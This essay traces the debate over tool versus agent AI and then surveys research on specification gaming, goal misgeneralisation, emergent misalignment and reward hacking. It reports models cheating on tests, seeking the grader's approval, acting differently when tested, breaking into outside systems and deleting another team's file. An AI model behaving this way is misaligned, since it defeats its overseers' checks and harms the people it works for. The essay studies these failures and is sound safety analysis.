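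Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished. An off switch doesn't help someone who learns too late that they should use it. Wiener compared this person to a patient with healthy muscles who falls over because he can't sense where his legs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Anyone who starts a machine that runs too fast to interrupt should therefore check beforehand that its goal is the one they really want, and not just a similar one.

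Samuel answered that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel was right that a machine's purpose comes from people, but this doesn't answer Wiener. The bottle factory has no will and gets its purpose entirely from its owner, yet it still ruins him. Samuel also couldn't foresee how his program would play, because he had put in a method for finding the weights, not the weights themselves.

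Neither Samuel nor Wiener persuaded the other. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession". He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener still attributed the dangers of machines to human stupidity and not to any independent purpose in the machines.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

The dispute returned in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute. This charity worked on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people, and wanted to work out how to give such an AI a goal in harmony with human wishes. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent experts had checked the argument that the goal was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail if nobody can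 test and correct them, and this one would get only one attempt.

Karnofsky proposed building tools instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the user reject it. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in most or all modern software, and so leave the execution out.

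He thought it a mistake to describe a tool as wanting anything. A tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it has no reason to deceive the user, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring about a result in the world. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle", an agent that people have confined and allow only to answer questions.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, while a tool would show both to a person, who would reject the first at once.

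Karnofsky also answered the objection that collecting data is itself an action, arguing that a tool can work with the data it has and recommend that people collect more. He addressed the objection that competitors might build agents anyway to gain power by arguing that programmers that reckless would probably also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe.

### What a person can check in a plan

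Before the review, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had argued that an AI needs goals even to answer questions, because finding a good answer requires it to decide what to learn and pick one response out of an enormous number. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Karnofsky found the argument vague, since ordinary software already searches for good answers without acting on them.

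Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to the review made a more specific objection to Karnofsky's sketch of a tool as a loop that goes through all possible actions, predicts each outcome and reports the action with the highest score. No program can do this for hard problems. Even the trip agent's 10 steps with 20 choices each give about 10¹³ courses of action. Real planners search only a small part of the possibilities and often return a good answer rather than the best one. For example, some route-finding methods guarantee only that the route they find costs at most a fixed multiple of the cheapest route. If the multiple is 1.2 and the cheapest trip costs 300 euros, the planner may recommend one for 360. The recommendation therefore depends on the search method as well as the score, and a person has to understand both to predict it.

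The second step, displaying the plan, raises a harder problem because people may not be able to check what they are shown. A traveller can check a list of trains in a minute, but the full reason for a chess computer's recommended pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a more powerful system recommends a DNA sequence that will supposedly cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even how the resulting protein will fold.

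Designers could require plans that people understand, but then the program has to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers with 99.999% confidence that death is near and unavoidable. If the patient despairs and commits suicide, the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction has come true. A program that scores its answers by their results or their accuracy could choose this answer without any instruction to deceive.

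These objections show that removing the execution step does not remove every danger. Leaving execution to a person still helps when people can check a plan more easily than they could produce it, as with a route or a machine-checked proof, but it adds little protection when nobody can judge the plan.

Yudkowsky also disputed that most software waits for approval. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without the driver's approval, and a factory robot carries out movements rather than suggesting them to a worker.

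By 2016 Karnofsky had become less confident in tools, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for results and seemed to make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Modern neural networks also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer, though he had previously expected this to be possible. He still thought tools had some potential.

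### Plans that include the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that even a tool that works perfectly might recommend replacing itself with an agent. When someone asks a planning tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the tool itself, which is fast and unusually good at planning. For many goals, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might have people consult the tool at every step and follow its advice, with much the same effect.

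The trip planner shows why the recommendation can be sound. A list of connections produced on Friday may be out of date if a train is cancelled on Monday. A planner left running with access to the payment card could book another train within seconds. Leaving it on is therefore a better plan for arriving by Tuesday than any fixed list, and a tool that ranked plans accurately would put it first.

One commenter objected that a tool stops when it has answered. Armstrong replied that a program told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that creates an agent. Another commenter suspected that the words "tool" and "agent" really describe how people use a program. Armstrong thought the concepts were clear at the extremes and muddled in the middle. He acknowledged that his argument was certain to hold only in a toy example, and that working out how far it extends to real systems would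 take much longer.

The problem arises only if a planner can use itself as a resource in its plans. Google Maps can't, because all its possible answers are routes. Designers can therefore avoid the problem by restricting what counts as a plan, but a planner meant to handle any task has no such restriction.

### Speed, learning and the pressure towards agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools even if tools are safer. The first is economic. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and they would usually prefer not to have to drive there. A person who approves each action also slows the system down. By Amdahl's law, if that person accounts for a fraction f of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than 1/f times as fast.

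Suppose the trip planner takes 10 seconds to prepare a booking and the traveller takes 90 seconds to check it. Even an infinitely fast planner would reduce the total only from 100 seconds to 90, while removing the traveller would reduce it to 10. As the software gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the total time, and a company gains more by removing them.

People can also make the results worse. In a form of chess in which people work with a chess program, strong players at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games, including mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Today, the human players mostly prepare openings.

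Chess is a favourable case for the argument because the program has an exact definition of winning. A traveller checking a booking may have information the planner lacks, such as that they can't sleep on buses. The time approval takes also depends on how often the agent needs it. If only one of 50 steps is a payment, the traveller can approve that step and let the agent carry out the other 49 without approval.

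Gwern's other reason is that systems that choose their own actions learn better. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. Each measurement shows only whether the material is solid or liquid at one temperature. If the program measures at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand measurements to locate the melting point to within a degree. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can halve the remaining range every time, as in binary search, and needs only ten.

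The Go program AlphaGo shows the same advantage on a larger scale. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained, which raised it from professional level to well above any person. Gwern adds that an agent can always do as well as a tool, because it can learn to do nothing where actions don't help. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act.

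The learning argument supports a narrower conclusion than the economic one. Many of the actions that Gwern lists take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a question. They make a system more capable without giving it power over anything outside. AlphaGo, for example, trained by choosing actions, but it could only change the position on a Go board. Designers can therefore get many of the benefits of learning through action in systems that only give advice. However, some knowledge requires action in the world, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

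Both sides could find support in later developments. The first widely used chatbots could discuss almost any subject without acting on anything, much as Karnofsky had expected of general AI. Developers then turned the same kind of model into an agent by putting it into a harness. This was easy because calculating and acting were separate steps, and, as commenters on Karnofsky's objection had pointed out in 2012, anyone who can leave out the execution step can also add it.

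*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a commercial pressure similar to the one Gwern described, in which AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It adds that developers can't simply decide to produce a docile tool, because training an AI to solve harder problems also tends to make it behave more like an agent. Stein measured growth in agents' use of functions that change something outside the computer, which fits the commercial explanation.

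### The case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to a single powerful agent. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of specialised AI services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, and delivering a result. Some services might help develop new ones. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do, without any one system pursuing a long-term goal. Gwern summarises Drexler as accepting that agency has benefits but arguing that narrow tools will win economically.

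For the trip, one service would find connections, another would compare prices and a third would buy the ticket the traveller picked. Each has a short specification, so engineers can test it separately and replace it if it fails. The traveller can also predict that the price comparison service will never buy anything, because it has no way to pay.

The arrangement works less well when the task can't be divided in advance. If the best flight is full, a collection of services needs a person or another program to decide whether to try another airport, take a train or change the date. A program that repeatedly chooses which service to call next in order to arrange the trip meets the usual definition of an agent. The system as a whole is then no longer bounded, even though each service still is.

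Services can also produce behaviour together that none of them produces alone, as the two pricing rules did with the book about flies. Drexler's services would need limits on how they affect each other as well as on what each one does.

### What a goal does to prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to illustrate three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance calculates what the computer's circuits will do from the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the program runs as designed and works out the next move from its instructions. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and predicts the move that such a player ought to make.

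Predicting a chess computer's moves from the physical stance is hopeless in practice, and predicting them from the design stance means doing the program's calculations. The intentional stance requires only some knowledge of chess. Because it is a method of prediction, it also doesn't require settling whether the computer has a will, which Samuel denied. But it isn't informative for every system. As Karnofsky noted, one can describe any set of actions as maximising something. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees adds nothing to knowing how a thermostat works.

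Against a much stronger player, the stance predicts the result better than it predicts the moves. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of about 0.99, so the weaker player can be almost certain of losing. But if the weaker player can guess each of the stronger player's moves with a probability of one half, the chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

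This differs from the unpredictability of dice. A program that plays random legal moves is also hard to predict from move to move, but it will lose to any competent player. Yampolskiy suggests measuring the difference by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, a quantity called Bayesian surprise. An observer learns almost nothing new about a fair die from another throw, but a brilliant move can reveal a possibility they hadn't considered and change their whole assessment of the game.

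However, the observer has to know the goal to predict the outcome. If a champion is secretly trying to lose to a child, the same skill makes a loss nearly certain. Knowing the goal also lets the observer predict only the parts of the outcome that the goal specifies. The traveller who asks to arrive by Tuesday for under 400 euros can expect a capable agent to manage that, but may not foresee a night bus with two changes. Wiener had made the same point about a machine that learns from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country really wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival.

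Greater skill therefore makes an agent's success at its goal more predictable, but it doesn't tell people whether they have stated the goal correctly.

Observers can sometimes predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its final goal. Almost any large project needs energy, money or materials, so a capable agent is likely to acquire them. In an example that Yampolskiy quotes, people who found an alien machine could guess from its superconducting cables that it moved electricity efficiently, even if they did not know what the electricity was for.

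### Testing Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can fully predict an AI smarter than any person is a proof by contradiction:

1. Let S be a system smarter than every person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict all of S's decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions as S.
4. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as S, which contradicts step 1.

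This reasoning is sound in chess, because anyone who could always predict a champion's next move could play as well as the champion by making that move. Outside such cases, the fourth step depends on what "smart" means. If a person needs a month to correctly predict a decision that the system makes in a second, most people would not call them equally smart. If being smart includes being fast, there is no contradiction. The proof then does not rule out slow predictions, though these are of little use to someone who has to decide in time whether to press the off switch.

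The second step is also about predicting all decisions, so a person who foresees 99 out of 100 has not refuted the proof. Even a beginner can predict a champion's move when the rules allow only one. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance.

A program that is less capable than a person overall can still surprise people, because it may search a part of the problem that people struggle with and find strategies that nobody anticipated. The unpredictability of today's agents is therefore not evidence that they are smarter than their users.

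The proof also allows for predictions about what a system will not do. Yampolskiy's example is turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, which is impossible at any level of intelligence. Engineers can set similar limits, such as the trip agent's prepaid card, which the agent cannot overdraw however well it reasons.

Such exclusions are only as reliable as people's knowledge of what is possible. Human psychology, unlike chemistry, is not well understood, and people have repeatedly found surprising ways to influence each other. An agent might know facts that let it succeed by a method nobody would have recognised in advance. Yampolskiy quotes the comparison that people of the 10th century could not have contained those of the 20th, although both were human. The trip agent, for example, might persuade a hotel clerk to do things that the card's spending limit doesn't prevent.

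Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. This goes further than the proof, which concerns exact decisions, because many different decisions can be safe. The conclusion is more plausible for an agent that can affect anything than for one with a few well-understood actions. His paper also states a practical consequence, known as Vinge's Principle after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who builds an agent smarter than themselves has to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do, so they need reasons to trust the design that don't depend on checking each decision beforehand.

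### Scientist AI and the limits of autonomy

In 2025 two groups of researchers renewed the case against building ever more capable agents. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Both parts would express uncertainty, and neither would pursue a goal in the world.

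The proposal goes further than Karnofsky's, which was to leave out the step that carries out an action. Bengio and colleagues also want to change how the system learns, because an AI trained to imitate or please people might acquire goals that nobody intended. They suggest that Scientist AI could help with research and supervise agents. As a supervisor, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

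The older objections apply to parts of this plan. If Gwern is right, a system that can't run its own experiments will learn more slowly. Scientist AI could recommend experiments to people, as Karnofsky suggested for his tool, but they would have to wait for the results. Yudkowsky's example of the patient shows that a question-answering system can do harm if its training rewards self-fulfilling predictions. Someone could also build an agent around Scientist AI by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The design may keep the system from acquiring goals, but only rules about its use could stop people from supplying them. To supervise agents, it would also need a definition of harm, which is as hard to write for a probability estimate as for a proof.

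In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face arrange systems on a scale, from programs in which the model's output doesn't affect what runs next to agents that write and run their own code without preset limits. They argue that the risks to people grow with each step, because people give up more control, and that developers should not build agents of the last kind.

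A possible reply is that the last step is hard to locate. Many programming agents already write and run their own code, but in a workspace that restricts which files and websites they can reach. Whether such an agent is fully autonomous depends on those restrictions, and its owner can loosen them one at a time. Each change, such as letting the agent install a program or send a message without asking, may save an hour of work and seem harmless.

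Gwern's economic argument is a more serious problem for the proposal. Keeping people in charge slows a developer down, and competitors who don't do it may win the customers. This suggests that developers won't follow the recommendation consistently, even if it is right, without laws, liability or customers who insist on it. Keeping a person in the process may also achieve little if the work arrives too fast. Gwern cites signs that operational pressure was turning the human operators of US military drones into rubber stamps while officials promised that a person would always make the decision.

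## Agents that are trained rather than written (2013 onward)

Arthur Samuel chose which features of a board position his checkers program scored and let training find only their weights. Designers of modern neural networks choose far less. In 2013 researchers at the London company DeepMind trained a network to play seven Atari video games. They gave the network the screen images, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no description of any game.

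The designer of a trained agent provides an objective, a training method, and either data or an environment to practise in. Training produces a list of numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. If a booking script pays twice, a programmer can look for the line that sends the payment, but a trained network has no separate line for any behaviour because the same weights contribute to many behaviours.

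Designers accept this because nobody knows how to write programs by hand for many useful tasks. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶, and no one has written rules that pick out every legible handwritten 7 among them. Networks trained on 60,000 labelled digits classify more than 99% of new ones correctly.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that bring a high reward, which is a number calculated by a formula the designer has picked. A simple version repeats three steps:

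1. **Action.** The network takes in the current situation and computes a probability for each possible action. The computer draws one at random according to those probabilities.
2. **Reward.** The environment changes and returns a number, which is often zero.
3. **Adjustment.** At the end of an attempt, the training program compares the total reward with the average of earlier attempts. If the total was higher, it changes the weights slightly so that the actions in this attempt become more probable. If it was lower, they become less probable.

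Suppose a designer wants an agent to win boat races in a game that lasts 300 seconds. Finishing the course takes 60 seconds and earns 100 points once. The course also has a lagoon, where a boat going in circles hits a target worth 10 points every 5 seconds. Circling for the whole game therefore earns 60 × 10 = 600 points.

At first the agent happens to circle in 5% of games and finishes the race in the rest, so its average score is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 600 = 125 points. Finishing scores 25 points below this average, so training makes it a little less likely. Circling scores 475 points above it, so training makes it much more likely. As the agent circles more often, the average rises towards 600 and finishing falls further below it, until the agent almost always circles.

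A bigger reward for finishing does not solve the problem. If finishing earns 1,000 points, the best strategy is to circle for 240 seconds, collect 480 points and finish in the last minute, for a total of 1,480. A better fix is to award one point for each percent of the course the boat advances and deduct one for each percent it falls back, so that a full circle earns nothing. More generally, rewards along the way can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based", meaning they depend only on the difference in value between one position and the next (Google DeepMind, 2020).

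OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case. The game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

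This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. Researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a training or test score. OpenAI says it happens because it is difficult to state exactly what an agent should do, so designers reward something similar that is easier to measure. The Mars Polar Lander also followed a faulty specification, but its engineers had specified the fatal response themselves, whereas here the designers specified only the score and training searched for behavior that raised it.

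### Loopholes in digital evolution

Researchers had met the same problem in digital evolution, which copies candidate designs with random changes, scores each copy with a "fitness function" and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of the results.

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored them on their average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping they would develop legs or snake-like movements. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly made them fast. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

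In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system for braking aircraft on a carrier. He expected a hard problem, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt's program found this overflow quickly because it raised the score, whereas the one in binary search went unnoticed for years.

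Charles Ofria, who studied mutation in self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. The copying rate still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying when those inputs appeared. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes did the work that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance. Deleting the programs that failed favoured those that behaved differently in the test, even though none of them understood that they were being tested. This made the test a poor guide to how programs behaved outside it.

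Lehman and colleagues selected these accounts from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. They are still evidence that exploiting a loophole doesn't require a neural network or an intelligent agent.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn an unwanted goal from a reward that correctly expresses what the designers want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which a character has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end.

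The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of it in a new situation because it acts competently as if it were maximising a different reward, R′. In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go to the right" always earned the same reward, so no test on such levels could have distinguished the two goals.

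*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and related terms for reward hacking, but the two need different fixes, which were a better reward for the boat and more varied training for the CoinRun agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent sought it out far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

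This repair works only if the designers know what to vary. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. The training fitted both "line" and "yellow" as the goal, so whether this counts as a failure depends on which one the designers meant. A trip agent could similarly learn to book the first connection on the page if the cheapest one always came first during training.

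"Goal" here means a description of what the agent does, and more than one description may fit. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further experiments better supported "go to the right".

### Narrow training that changes everything else

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

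The rate depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So the effect depended on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code being insecure.

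In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and no examples to imitate. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This suggests that training on bad answers brings out a kind of character the model had already learned to represent.

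Not every model is susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports worse answers in all four model families tested. The two open models among them were also above that size, so the findings are compatible.

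Some fixes look easy. In five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. Wang and colleagues removed the effect from a fine-tuned model with about 200 harmless examples.

But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a repair can hide misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when they told it to format its answers like code. Models trained on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code could still misbehave when the prompt resembled code.

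The cue can be ordinary. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

### What learning to cheat does to a model

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, but developers can also reward bad conduct by accident, because they train models on coding tasks that a program marks automatically. GenProg, an early program that used evolution to repair software, had already exploited such marking. When it had to fix a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

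Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether learning such tricks affects other behaviour, as Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported in 2025. They trained a model on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then put it in invented situations, including one where it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where they never learned. The prompts contained hints about how to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often models discover how to cheat by themselves.

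An instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks prevented the wider effect, although the model still cheated. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same message beforehand, using about 56,000 artificial documents. The model's answers about cheating were favourable afterwards, but training made it more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents, so its answers were a poor guide to how training would change it. The success of the simpler instruction is also uncertain. Another group found no benefit in the models it tested, and Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the instruction could later trigger misalignment.

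The effect is sometimes narrower. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no general malice.

Teaching a model good rules does not reliably protect it from later training that rewards breaking them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught versions of a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, a set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for cheating on coding tasks. The original model's rate of cheating on one test rose from 3% to 38%, and the versions taught the rules also learned to cheat. The rules still had some effect, since those versions cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike those in training.

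In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The models with rules changed more slowly, but by the end they gave harmful answers about as often as the original model. Before 92% of those answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model's reasoning included such an argument before 34% of its harmful answers.

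Training may also teach a model to work out what the marking program rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version. They gave one copy invented documents in which the marking program preferred a certain coding style and the developer preferred the opposite. They gave the other copy documents in which these preferences were reversed. If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap of 60 percentage points would show that the model followed the marking program's preference. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap.

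The gap in the marker's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. In one example, a late version was asked for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that the marker rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. As in CoinRun, pleasing the marker and doing the task usually earn the same reward in training, so the difference appears only when they conflict.

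Released models also cheat. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face that same month, apparently mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked.

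Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often models cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The lowest rates show that training capable agents does not have to lead to frequent cheating.

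Instructions help less reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models security exercises. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

### What training gains and what it costs

The main advantage of training is that the system can handle inputs no programmer listed. The booking script fails if the railway renames a button, while a trained agent can usually read the new page, a misspelled message from the traveller, or a strike notice in Polish. Wang and colleagues describe the promise of language models as solving problems "their creators did not anticipate". For a traveller who cares only about arriving by Tuesday, the trained agent may therefore be more predictable than the script, even though its individual actions are less predictable.

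However, predictions about a trained agent rest mostly on tests, so they are reliable only for situations that resemble the tests in the ways that affect the agent's behavior. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin on the right. Nobody can find out which similarities matter by reading the agent's weights the way a programmer reads the conditions in a script.

A trained agent's behavior also needs two explanations, one of why training produced it and one of how the weights carry it out. The first is easy to give for the boat that goes in circles, because circling scores more, but the second is much harder. For large models, even the first can be hard. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security exercises, Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning behind the most serious case and could not identify a single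 cause. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

Developers have less precise control over a trained agent than over a written one. A programmer can change one line of a script and check which other parts use it. The developers of a trained agent usually have to train it again, which may change behaviour they did not intend to touch, as training on insecure code did. Training can also improve behaviour it did not directly target. Anthropic found that adding more exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training.

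## How repeatable and foreseeable language-model agents are (2023 onward)

A trained agent's behaviour can vary even without retraining. The trip agent may book a train in one run and a flight in the next when given the same request twice on the same day. Its owner needs to know how often this happens and how well a hundred test runs predict the next one.

### Why two runs of the same agent differ

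The main cause of variation is the deliberately random draw of each word. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the computer raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add to 1. Suppose the model gives "train" a probability of 0.6 and "flight" 0.4. A temperature of 1 leaves these values unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At a temperature of zero, the computer always picks the more likely word.

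Agents often vary between runs even at temperature zero, which should make them deterministic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and attribute the remaining variation to computer arithmetic and server load. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition, so an agent's next word can depend on how busy the server is.

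Such differences are tiny and can change which word the model picks only when two words are almost equally likely. But the agent's loop can amplify them. If a rounding error makes the agent search for flights in one run and trains in another, the two runs have different web pages in their contexts from then on, and every later choice can differ too.

Engineers can remove the rounding differences by making the computer always add in the same order, though this usually makes it slower. Even a fully repeatable agent would be hard to predict, because a small change in the request can have as large an effect as a rounding error. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which changing a single character lowered accuracy on mathematical problems by more than 5%.

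### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps and 49% for 70. To complete 70 steps 99% of the time, the agent could make no more than about one error per 7,000 steps on average.

Both assumptions are too simple. Agents observe the results of their actions, so they can notice and repair mistakes. If the agent in the example repaired nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps would leave an unrepaired error, and it would complete 70 steps 93% of the time. Improving recovery can therefore help as much as avoiding errors, except when a step is irreversible, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

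Errors are also correlated. An agent that misreads the date on the first page will probably search for the wrong trains, compare the wrong prices and book the wrong hotel. Multiplying the success rates of these steps would count one mistake several times.

### Time horizons and the half-life model

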